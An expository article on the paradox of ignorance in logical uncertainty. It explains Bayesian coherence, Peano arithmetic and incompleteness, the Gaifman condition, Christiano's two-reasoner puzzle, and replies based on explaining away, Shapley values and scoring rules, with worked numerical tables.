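# The paradox of ignorance: confidence in mathematical truths that cannot be proved case by case

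## Credence, proof and claims about all numbers

The paradox of ignorance is a puzzle about how confident a reasoner can be in an unproved mathematical statement that covers infinitely many cases. Suppose a computer can check any single case of a statement about every natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). It can never finish checking them all, and some true statements of this kind cannot be proved from the accepted axioms of arithmetic either. A reasoner who is confident in such a statement seems to vouch for the result of a check that it cannot complete. A reasoner who is not confident may be certain of each case yet unsure that all of them hold, which also seems odd. The computer scientist Paul Christiano introduced the name in 2014 for a related puzzle, in which a weak reasoner can gain confidence in a general statement by working through easy cases, while a stronger reasoner who knew those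 cases from the start has nothing to learn from them.

The puzzle arises in reasoning about unproved mathematics, which needs both probability theory and mathematical logic. The two fit together less well than one might expect. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare probability to a pair of scales, with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows endlessly from its axioms.

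### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who study how credences should fit together and change. Most of them accept two core norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out in full.

The first norm is that credences should obey the probability axioms. These require that no credence is negative, that anything bound to be true has credence 1, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true, where P(A) is the credence in A. So P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. A standard defence of the axioms appeals to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is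 false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person spends $105 to get back $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The second norm governs learning. On learning E, and nothing else, a reasoner should discard the possibilities in which E is false and scale up the rest until they sum to 1. The new credence in a hypothesis H is then

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

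and the name for this step is conditioning. Bayes' theorem rearranges the formula into the shape that people most often use:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in a comment on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure that it is correct (H). A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring (E). A correct formula must pass this test, so P(E | H) = 1. Corfield puts the credence that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1. P(E) is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the credence in the formula rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If the person had already been certain that the formula would pass, P(E) would have been 1 and the credence in the formula would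 have stayed at 0.5.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

Corfield's example is awkward because whether the formula is right is a matter of proof, not chance, and the person could in principle have settled it by thinking harder. Yuan raises the same difficulty more starkly by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people who consider the question will give a credence of about 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits, even though the digit is fixed and a definite procedure would find it if we had enough computing power.

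For credences in mathematical sentences, the probability axioms have to connect with logic. In Yuan's version, a trivial truth such as 0 = 0 gets credence 1, equivalent sentences get equal credence, and the credence in φ is the sum of the credences in "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ", for any sentence ψ. If the accepted axioms of arithmetic also have credence 1, every sentence provable from them must have it too, because relative to those axioms a provable sentence is equivalent to 0 = 0. Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms and assign 1 to everything provable from the accepted axioms. A coherent reasoner is therefore logically omniscient, meaning it knows every consequence of what it accepts.

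Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. The calculation that yields it is very long but finite, and each step follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the calculation amounts to a proof. A coherent reasoner must then have credence 1 in 7 and credence 0 in each of the other nine digits. Someone who gives each digit a credence of 1/10 is incoherent, even though the credences sum to 1, because they give 0.1 to a sentence that has a proof and 0.1 to each of nine sentences that have refutations. This person will pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the digit is 3, and will certainly lose the $10, although only someone who has done the calculation can see this in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs.

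No human meets that standard, which is why there are theories that relax coherence. The strict version is still useful because it removes all the doubt that more calculation could remove. An omniscient reasoner is certain of every digit of π. It can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms do not settle, and arithmetic has such sentences.

### Peano arithmetic and its sentences

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that phrases such as "for every" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives seven axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA adds the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that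 a formula of arithmetic can express, so the list of axioms is infinite. But a machine can check whether a given sentence is on the list, and so can check any supposed proof line by line. PA proves a sentence if there is a finite derivation of it from these axioms, and refutes a sentence if it proves the negation.

Goldbach's conjecture, which goes back to a 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let φ(n) be the statement that 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes. Then φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and φ(3) hold because 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7. Each φ(n) is an instance of the conjecture, and a finite computation can check it by subtracting each prime below 2n + 4 from 2n + 4 and testing whether any remainder is prime. The conjecture is the universal claim U that φ(n) holds for every natural number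 n.

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it. A problem list from a workshop on AI and number theory at the American Institute of Mathematics includes it among problems "generally viewed to be out of reach of current methods". In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two positive integers with an odd number of prime factors each. Primes qualify because they have one factor, but so do 8 and 12, which have three each when repeated factors are counted separately. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the proof in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). Goldbach's conjecture itself was still open on 4 December 2026, the date of a preprint by Karazoupis (2026), *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses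 it as a test case for proof-checking software.

Logicians call a universal claim with checkable instances a Π1 sentence. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every m there is an n such that some checkable condition holds." One example is the Collatz conjecture, which ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, also lists as open. It concerns a procedure that starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that every starting number m reaches 1 after some number of steps n. Starting from 5, the run goes 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which takes five steps. A computer can check any given pair of m and n, but it may be unable to check the claim for a given m, because a run that has not reached 1 after a billion steps might still do so later.

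A computer can refute a false universal claim such as "every φ(n) holds" by finding a counterexample, but it cannot prove a true one by checking cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A program that works upward from 4 will reach that number, and its record of failed attempts to write the number as such a sum is a refutation that PA can reproduce step by step. The same holds for every false Π1 sentence, and the refutation does not need induction. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever. PA proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every later instance, each by its own computation, but a proof is finite and cannot include a separate computation for every number. A proof of U therefore needs a general argument, and nothing guarantees that PA has one.

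A sentence is independent of PA when PA neither proves nor refutes it. If a universal claim were false, PA would refute it, so a universal claim that is independent of PA must be true. A proof that PA cannot decide Goldbach's conjecture would therefore also prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it would need methods stronger than PA. This inference fails for Π2 sentences. The Collatz conjecture, for example, could be false because one run climbs for ever, and a computation that follows the run would never reveal this.

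### Truths that Peano arithmetic does not prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA neither proves nor refutes some true sentences in its own language, as Bezhanishvili states the result in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that a computation can check whether x codes a proof of the sentence with code y. He then constructed a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. If PA proved G, some number would code that proof, and PA could prove that it does. PA would then also prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, it does not prove G. No number then codes a proof of G, so G is true. The result extends to any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise, so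 adding G as an axiom produces a larger theory with an undecided sentence of its own.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a more natural example. Let Con(PA) be the sentence "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1", which expresses the consistency of PA. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is a universal claim whose instances can each be checked. We can check the instance for n by decoding n and seeing whether it is a PA derivation that ends in 0 = 1. PA proves every instance. But if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it does not prove Con(PA). If PA also proves no false statements of the form "there is a number n such that C(n)", where C is a checkable condition, then it does not refute Con(PA) either.

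Hardly any mathematician doubts that Con(PA) is true, since the ordinary numbers satisfy all of PA's axioms, and the usual axioms of set theory prove it. "Unprovable" always means unprovable from particular axioms. Set theory cannot prove its own consistency either, if it is consistent.

Incompleteness also implies that no program can compute coherent credences, so no computer, however fast, can be logically omniscient. Demski and Garrabrant state the result for theories as rich as PA. If a program computed such credences exactly, one could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, at each step keeping the sentence or its negation, whichever had the higher credence given the sentences already kept. This would produce a consistent theory extending PA whose axioms a machine could recognise and which proved or refuted every sentence. Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory.

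PA decides each instance of Con(PA) correctly but leaves Con(PA) itself undecided, because structures other than the ordinary numbers also satisfy its axioms. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms are true. Suppose we add to PA the negation of Con(PA), "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The resulting theory is consistent, because a contradiction would give a proof of Con(PA), and PA has none. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, so this one does too. In that model, some object c satisfies the condition "codes a proof of 0 = 1".

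The object c cannot be 0, 1, 10¹⁰⁰ or any other ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves is true in all its models. PA also proves, for each ordinary number n, that anything other than 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n is larger than n. So c is larger than every ordinary number, and so are the further objects c − 1, c + 1 and 2c. A model with such extra "numbers" is called a nonstandard model. The "proof" that c codes is not a real derivation, since real derivations have ordinary code numbers. In this model the sentence "a counterexample exists" is true, although no ordinary number is a counterexample.

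Induction in PA does not exclude c, because it applies only to properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and in a nonstandard model no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers. So although zero is ordinary and the successor of every ordinary number is ordinary, it does not follow by induction that everything in the model is ordinary. If Goldbach's conjecture is true and independent of PA, then some nonstandard model contains an "even number" that is not the sum of two of the model's "primes". No search through ordinary numbers, however far beyond 4 × 10¹⁸, would find it.

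A coherent reasoner's remaining doubt can also be explained in terms of models. According to a theorem that Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman, credences that give PA's axioms 1 are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over the models of PA, with the credence in each sentence equal to the probability that it is true in a randomly drawn model. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is the same in every model, and every instance of Con(PA) is true in every model, so each instance has credence 1. Con(PA) is true in only some of the models, so a coherent reasoner may give it a credence of 0.9 by putting the remaining 0.1 on nonstandard models in which some c codes a proof of 0 = 1. The probability axioms allow this. Ruling it out requires a further condition, such as the Gaifman condition, which ties the credence in a universal claim to the credences in its finite parts.

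## The two forms of the puzzle

One form of the puzzle concerns a single ideal reasoner who is certain of every instance of a universal claim but has no proof of the claim. A short argument seems to show that this reasoner must also be certain of the claim, as though it had checked infinitely many cases. The other form, Christiano's, compares two reasoners with different amounts of computing power. It uses only the ordinary rule for learning from evidence and doesn't require an infinite check.

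### The unfinished case analysis

Let U be a universal claim that is true but that PA does not prove, such as Con(PA). Let F_n be the event that n is the first counterexample, so that φ fails at n and holds for every smaller number. The argument is a proof by cases in which the list of cases never ends:

1. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA has credence 1 in every instance of U that PA proves.
2. Exactly one of U, F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on is true.
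3. So each F_n has credence 0.
4. Credences over an exhaustive list of exclusive cases sum to 1.

Therefore the reasoner's credence in U is 1, although PA has no proof of U.

Premise 1 is part of the definition of coherence. Since U is true, PA proves each of its instances φ(0), φ(1), and so on, so the reasoner has credence 1 in each.

Premise 2 holds because every nonempty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, so if U is false, there is a smallest counterexample. No two of the cases can be true together. For example, F_3 requires φ(3) to fail, while F_7 requires it to hold.

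Premise 3 follows from premise 1. F_n can happen only if φ(n) fails, and the reasoner's credence that φ(n) fails is 0. Since an event cannot be more probable than something it entails, the reasoner's credence in F_n must also be 0.

Premise 4 is harmless for a finite list, where the probability axioms already imply it. For an infinite list it needs a further rule, countable additivity, by which the credence that one of an infinite series of exclusive cases is true equals the sum of their separate credences. The rule gives sensible answers in familiar examples. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first head comes on toss one with probability 1/2, on toss two with probability 1/4, on toss three with probability 1/8, and so on. These add up to 1, which leaves probability 0 for a run of tails that never ends. In the present case the sum is

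P(U) + P(F_0) + P(F_1) + P(F_2) + … = 1,

and since every term after the first is 0, P(U) must be 1.

Without countable additivity the argument stalls. The probability axioms alone give only a finite sum for each n:

P(U) + P(F_0) + … + P(F_n) + P(the first counterexample is larger than n) = 1.

Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in U. The last term is then 0.1 when n is 10, and it is still 0.1 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. Each of these sums is correct, so the reasoner's credences satisfy the axioms. Premise 4 rules them out because it requires the last term to shrink towards 0 as n grows.

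The Gaifman condition is the same requirement in another form. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a link between the probabilities of quantified sentences, such as "for every n, φ(n)", and the limits of the probabilities of finite conjunctions. The credence that φ holds up to n is 1 − P(F_0) − … − P(F_n), so requiring P(U) to equal the limit of these credences amounts to requiring the infinite sum above to equal 1. Here each finite conjunction has credence 1, so the limit is also 1.

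The argument constrains credences in U but gives nobody a way to find out that U is true. If U is true, the credence in it must be 1, and if U is false, PA refutes it and the credence must be 0. A reasoner with a credence of 0.9 breaks the constraint either way, but may have proved nothing that shows whether to raise or lower that credence. To apply the argument to Goldbach's conjecture, a reasoner would first have to know that PA proves every instance. PA proves an instance exactly when the instance is true, so this amounts to knowing the conjecture.

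### What coherence allows

Coherence with PA imposes no such constraint. Coherent credences come from a probability distribution over the models of PA, and an independent U is true in some of those models and false in others, so a coherent reasoner can have any credence in it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) constructs examples of coherent credences by averaging, and the same method works here. If one complete and consistent extension of PA that contains U has weight q, and another that contains its negation has weight 1 − q, then every theorem of PA has credence 1 and U has credence q.

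Even q = 0 is coherent. A reasoner with that credence in Con(PA) is certain that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but also certain that 0 does not code one, that 1 does not, and so on for every number anyone could name. These beliefs are coherent because no finite set of them contradicts PA, which is all coherence requires.

The missing credence belongs to models in which U is false. The induction axioms still guarantee a smallest counterexample in each of these models, but it is one of the extra "numbers", so none of F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on is true there. Mercier and colleagues show that the distribution over models is itself countably additive. If the cases are models, the credences therefore add up properly and the list in premise 2 is incomplete. If the cases are instead possible answers to the question "which ordinary number, if any, is the first counterexample?", the list is complete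 but its credences sum to less than 1. Mathematicians normally mean the ordinary numbers, and on that reading premise 2 is true and the dispute is about premise 4. Mercier and colleagues also prove that the Gaifman condition follows automatically for a reasoner who considers only structures made up of the ordinary numbers.

A reasoner has a reason to leave some credence on the other models. Conditioning can never raise a credence of 0, so a reasoner who starts at 0 on a sentence cannot learn that it is true. Hutter and colleagues discuss the strong Cournot principle, which is intended to prevent this by giving every sentence that has a model a credence above 0. The negation of Con(PA) has a model, so the principle keeps the credence in Con(PA) below 1, whereas the Gaifman condition sets it at exactly 1. Hutter and colleagues point out that the two requirements are therefore inconsistent,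 though a weaker form of the Cournot principle is compatible with the Gaifman condition.

Someone who accepts all four premises is committed to much more than certainty about U. Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent credences which meet the Gaifman condition are 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. The Collatz conjecture shows how the result extends beyond universal claims with checkable instances. If the conjecture is true, each starting number has a finite run down to 1, and PA can reproduce that run, so the reasoner has credence 1 in every case and therefore in the conjecture. If it is false, some starting number never reaches 1. It is then true for every n that this number's run has not reached 1 after n steps. The reasoner has credence 1 in that universal claim and therefore 0 in the conjecture. Repeating this argument extends the result to sentences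 with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is".

No computer could have such credences. For universal claims alone, the reason is the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. "This program never stops" is a universal claim because it means that, for every n, the program is still running after n steps. Suppose some program listed exactly the true universal claims. One could run it alongside any program p and wait until either p stopped or "p never stops" appeared on the list. This would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Cook (2008) explains in *Incompleteness and Undecidability* that no program lists all the truths of arithmetic either. Mercier and colleagues use a theorem of Alfred Tarski to show that no formula of arithmetic even defines credences that meet the Gaifman condition.

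Dropping the condition helps only somewhat. No program computes coherent credences of any kind, but Mercier and colleagues construct some that a program can approach by printing, for any given sentence, a series of estimates that converge on its credence. The program never indicates how close the latest estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low, so Mercier and colleagues regard these credences as useless in practice.

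A weaker goal is for a computer to approach certainty in each true universal claim as it checks more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this goal at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They proved that a computable probability distribution that achieves this goal and meets some other plausible-looking conditions will assign low probability to some true Π2 sentences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the result.

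### Christiano's two reasoners

The name "paradox of ignorance" comes from *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, which Christiano wrote in 2014 as a student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research associate at MIRI. According to the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* on the paper, it proposes a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them based on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for reasoners with limited computing power, while still letting them draw useful inferences.

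Demski recounts the paradox in *The two-update problem, part 1*. Two reasoners want to know whether U is true. Both accept PA, and both are trying to compute the same ideal credences, which they can only approximate. One has a lot of computing power and the other has little. Each has a machine that reports whether φ(n) holds for any given n, but the machine slows down as n grows. U is true but PA does not prove it, so the powerful reasoner cannot settle the question by finding a proof.

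The powerful reasoner has already proved many of the easy instances. Its credence in them is 1, so conditioning on the machine's confirmation of one leaves its other credences unchanged. To learn anything new, it has to wait for the machine to work through large numbers. The limited reasoner has proved few instances, so it can ask the machine about many small numbers and learn from each answer. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes each answer as a surprise to the limited reasoner, and therefore as evidence for U, in *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*. The powerful reasoner thus needs more computation from the machine to reach a reasonable view. This is odd because we expect more information to help a reasoner, or at least not to hinder it.

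In a comment on Gietelink Oldenziel's post, Demski makes the comparison more exact by giving both reasoners the same credence in U, although one of them already knows the first two instances. A numerical example with ten known instances shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that both reasoners begin with a credence of 0.1 in U. Suppose also that each believes that, if U is false, every instance it does not yet know holds with probability 1/2, independently of the others. When the limited reasoner has seen k instances hold, its credence in U is

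P(U | k instances hold) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^k).

The numerator is the credence that U is true, in which case all k instances must hold. The second term in the denominator is the credence that U is false but the k instances still hold. For k = 2, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.325, or about 0.31. For k = 10, the second term is below 0.001, and the result is about 0.99. The reasoner who knew the first ten instances in advance stays at 0.1 until the machine reaches the eleventh.

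| Instances the machine has confirmed | Credence in U, limited reasoner | Credence in U, reasoner who knew the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

The better-informed reasoner eventually reaches 0.99, but ten instances later. If the machine takes one second for φ(0) and each instance takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten instances take about 17 minutes and the next ten take about 12 days.

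The example depends on the powerful reasoner still having a credence of 0.1 in U after proving ten instances. If it had started with the limited reasoner's credences and conditioned on each instance after proving it, its credence in U would already be 0.99. So the question is whether finding a proof should change a reasoner's other credences as much as hearing the result from a machine would. According to Demski, one way out Christiano suggests is that the two might have the same effect on the credence in U. Demski thinks this is harder to arrange than it sounds. In every scheme that Demski and Garrabrant had devised for computing approximate credences, accounting for a newly found proof did not look like conditioning.

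*The two-update problem, part 2* describes an attempt to turn it into conditioning. The reasoner starts out ignorant of logic, giving every sentence an independent credence of 1/2. When it proves that one sentence implies another, it discards the combinations of truth values that the proof excludes. But trivial proofs can distort its credences. When the reasoner proves that A implies "A or B" for a B it has not considered before, it discards the possibility that A is true and "A or B" is false, so the odds on A fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Proving that "A and B" implies A doubles the odds on A. With a new B each time, ten proofs of the first kind take the credence in A from 0.5 to below 0.001, and ten of the second kind take it from 0.5 to above 0.999. None of these proofs is evidence about whether A is true, yet someone who chose their order could push the credence in either direction. Demski also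 considered a much richer starting distribution, a mixture of all the distributions that a program can approximate. Conditioning on logical facts works there, but no program can approximate the mixture.

### From ten known instances to all of them

The numerical example also shows how the two puzzles are connected. The limited reasoner starts with credence 0.1 in U, 0.45 in F_0, 0.225 in F_1, 0.1125 in F_2 and so on, with the credence halving from each F_n to the next. These credences add up to 1, as premise 4 requires. The limited reasoner avoids the unfinished case analysis because premise 1 is false of it. It is unsure of instances that PA proves, so it has positive credence in each F_n. Each instance it checks removes one of these cases, and conditioning spreads that case's credence over all the remaining cases, including U.

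The reasoner who knew ten instances has credence 0 in F_0 to F_9. Its other credences are 0.1 in U, 0.45 in F_10, 0.225 in F_11 and so on, which add up to 1. A more powerful reasoner, who knows the first thousand instances and also has credence 0.1 in U, has credence 0.45 in F_1000. Each increase in power moves the same total of 0.9 to larger numbers. A reasoner who knows every instance has credence 0 in F_n for every ordinary number n. If its credence in U is still 0.1, the remaining 0.9 can only be on nonstandard models. These credences are coherent, but they violate premise 4.

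In a different series, each reasoner starts with the limited reasoner's credences and conditions on every instance it comes to know. The credence in U then rises from 0.1 through 0.31 and 0.99 towards 1, and this limit agrees with the conclusion of the unfinished case analysis. Both series approach knowledge of every instance, and they differ only in whether the credence in U rises.

The puzzles still need separate answers, because Christiano's does not depend on infinity. The same ten-instance lag appears if U is only the finite claim that φ(n) holds for every n up to a trillion, provided neither reasoner has time to check every case. An ideal reasoner could not doubt that claim, since checking every case would prove it, and countable additivity is irrelevant to it.

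### Which premise each resolution denies

Premise 3 follows from premise 1 and the ordinary probability axioms, so nobody can reject it alone. Premise 2 is secure if the cases concern ordinary numbers. In that case, one must reject premise 1 or premise 4, or accept the conclusion and, with it, certainty about every truth of arithmetic.

Those who deny premise 4 allow a reasoner to be certain of each instance but unsure of the general claim. Hutter and colleagues mention critics who think countable additivity lacks a good philosophical justification, but Josiah Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that bounded agents need it. Those who deny premise 1 allow a rational reasoner to be unsure of things it could prove. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops a Bayesian theory of this kind from an idea Ian Hacking published in 1967.

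Neither denial answers Christiano's example. The example does not use premise 4, and both of its reasoners already fall short of premise 1, though the powerful one comes closer. A reply must instead deny that the powerful reasoner's credence in U would still be 0.1 after ten proofs, or deny, as Gietelink Oldenziel does, that anything is wrong with that reasoner learning less from the easy cases.

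## Does knowing more cases make a reasoner learn less?

Gietelink Oldenziel's defence of the powerful reasoner relies on what statisticians call explaining away. When either of two causes could account for an effect, learning that one was present lowers the credence in the other. For example, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain for someone who knows that the sprinkler was on. According to *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, the powerful reasoner knows additional causes of the easy instances φ(0), φ(1) and so on. These instances therefore support U less strongly for it than for a limited reasoner, who knows of nothing but U that would make them true.

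### Rival causes

Let C be a possible cause that would make φ(0) and φ(1) hold whether or not U is true. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.1 in U, as before, and an independent credence of 0.2 in C. It also believes that if U and C are both false, each of the two instances holds with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If U is false, the probability that both hold is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4. After seeing both hold, the reasoner has the credence

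P(U | both hold) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.22.

If it then learns that C is true, its credence in U falls back to 0.1, because C guarantees both instances by itself. A reasoner who knew C from the start would rightly have stayed at 0.1 throughout.

A pattern in arithmetic can hold for many cases for a reason that does not apply to later ones. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. A theorem about factorisation in a number system that includes the square root of −163 explains this run, but does not extend beyond it. At n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who knew the theorem would have little reason to treat the forty primes as evidence that the pattern continues for ever.

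A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post pointed out that Christiano's powerful reasoner is in a different position. It knows φ(0) because it has computed φ(0), and a computation is not a rival cause. The sum 4 = 2 + 2 settles the first case of Goldbach's conjecture without suggesting that later cases might fail. The commenter allowed an exception for when an adversary shows a reasoner only numbers for which φ holds. Those instances would hold even if U were false, so they are no evidence for U. If nobody has filtered the cases, the commenter thought, instances that the reasoner has already computed should still raise its credence in U.

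Gietelink Oldenziel answered that he meant the causes to be other pieces of evidence, not the computations. He also agreed that the instances should raise the credence in U even for a reasoner who knows the causes. That is a large concession, because in the example above the two instances do not raise that credence for a reasoner who knows C. He expected a different way of assigning credit to account for the difference.

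### Averaging over orders of learning

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns together among its members. In this case the members are facts. Let v(S) be the credence in U of a reasoner who has learned exactly the facts in the set S. For each order in which the facts could arrive, one records how much each fact changes the credence when its turn comes. The Shapley value of a fact is the average of its changes over all the orders. For two facts A and B there are only two orders, so

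Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

If the two facts are φ(0) and φ(1), and there is no rival cause, the credence in U goes from 0.1 to 0.182 to 0.308. The instance that arrives first adds 0.082 and the other adds 0.126, so each has a Shapley value of 0.104. The rival cause gives a more interesting result. Let E be the fact that both instances hold:

| Order of learning | Change due to E | Change due to C | Final credence in U |
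|---|---|---|---|
| E, then C | +0.117 | −0.117 | 0.10 |
| C, then E | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.059 | −0.059 | 0.10 |

The instances now get positive credit even though the reasoner knows C, as Gietelink Oldenziel wanted. But the final credence is still 0.1. Conditioning on the facts already gives the same final credence in either order, and the Shapley value only changes how much credit each fact gets. A reasoner that added the 0.059 for E without subtracting the 0.059 for C would end up at 0.159, which conflicts with its own conditional credences.

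The method also needs a value of v for sets that leave out the instances. A reasoner who has always known φ(0) would have to work out what it would have believed without knowing φ(0), and it can't get that from its present credences.

### Ten explanations and no pattern

Demski accepts Gietelink Oldenziel's argument when a single explanation covers the first few cases and does not apply to later ones, but rejects it when the cases hold for unrelated reasons. If φ(0) holds for one reason, φ(1) for another and φ(2) for a third, each case has an explanation, but it still looks like a coincidence that they all hold. Demski thinks credence in U should then rise.

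The answer depends on what the reasoner believes about the causes. Suppose the reasoner is certain that each of the first ten instances has its own possible cause, and that each cause is present with probability 1/2, independently of U and of the other causes. Finding all ten causes then leaves its credence in U at 0.1, because the causes are no more likely if U is true.

Few reasoners would be that certain. Suppose instead that the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.1 that something common to all numbers guarantees a cause in every case, and 0.9 that the causes are unrelated. If they are unrelated, the probability of finding a cause in all ten cases is 1 in 1,024. Finding all ten therefore raises the reasoner's credence in a common source to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 0.99, and a common source would make U true. This is the limited reasoner's calculation with causes in place of instances.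 So explaining the cases one by one removes their support for U only if the reasoner was already sure that the explanations had nothing in common.

Demski also points out that the ignorant and informed reasoners in the two-instance version of the example must differ in more than what they know. Both have credence 0.1 in U, but the informed one already knows φ(0) and φ(1). If the ignorant one conditioned on those instances, its credence in U would rise to 0.31.

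The two reasoners also differ in the odds they give U against a later counterexample. The ignorant reasoner has credence 0.1 in U and 0.225 in "the first counterexample is 2 or larger", giving odds of 4 to 9. Learning φ(0) and φ(1) rules out neither possibility, so it should not change these odds. The informed reasoner has credences of 0.1 and 0.9, giving odds of 1 to 9. It therefore disagrees with the ignorant reasoner on a question that the two instances do not help to answer. Demski writes, "It doesn't think it should learn from them!"

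This resolves much of the paradox. The informed reasoner learns about U more slowly because it is more pessimistic about U than its knowledge of φ(0) and φ(1) requires. That knowledge does not by itself slow learning. Demski was still not satisfied, because the example casts doubt on a more general hope about accuracy.

### When the more accurate reasoner falls behind

Demski left open whether a reasoner whose credences are more accurate than another's will still be more accurate after both learn the same facts, when accuracy is measured by a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each credence according to how far it is from the truth. It is proper if reasoners minimise their expected penalty by reporting the credences they actually have. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, gives the example of squared error, where the penalty for a credence c is (1 − c)²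 if the sentence is true and c² if it is false.

Suppose φ(0), φ(1) and U are all true. Before learning anything, the ignorant reasoner has a credence of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55 in each instance. The penalties are then:

| Sentence | Ignorant, before | Informed, before | Ignorant, after | Informed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(0) | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ(1) | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
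| Total | 1.215 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The hope fails for squared error and for any other rule that adds up penalties sentence by sentence and gives smaller penalties to credences closer to the truth. Before the two instances are announced, the informed reasoner is more accurate overall, because the reasoners are equally accurate on U and the informed one is more accurate on the instances. Afterwards, the ignorant reasoner is more accurate overall, because they are equally accurate on the instances and the ignorant one is more accurate on U. These rules measure the accuracy of a reasoner's current credences, but not how it would respond to evidence, which depends on its conditional credences.

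If U were false because of some later counterexample, the order would not reverse. The informed reasoner would have the lower error both before learning (0.01 against 0.415) and afterwards (0.01 against 0.095). Neither reasoner knows whether U is true, so neither can tell which of them is doing better. After learning the two instances, the ignorant reasoner expects an error on U of 0.21 from its own credence of 0.31 and 0.26 from the other's 0.1. The informed reasoner expects 0.09 from its own credence and 0.13 from the other's. Each therefore has reason, by its own standards, to keep its own credence.

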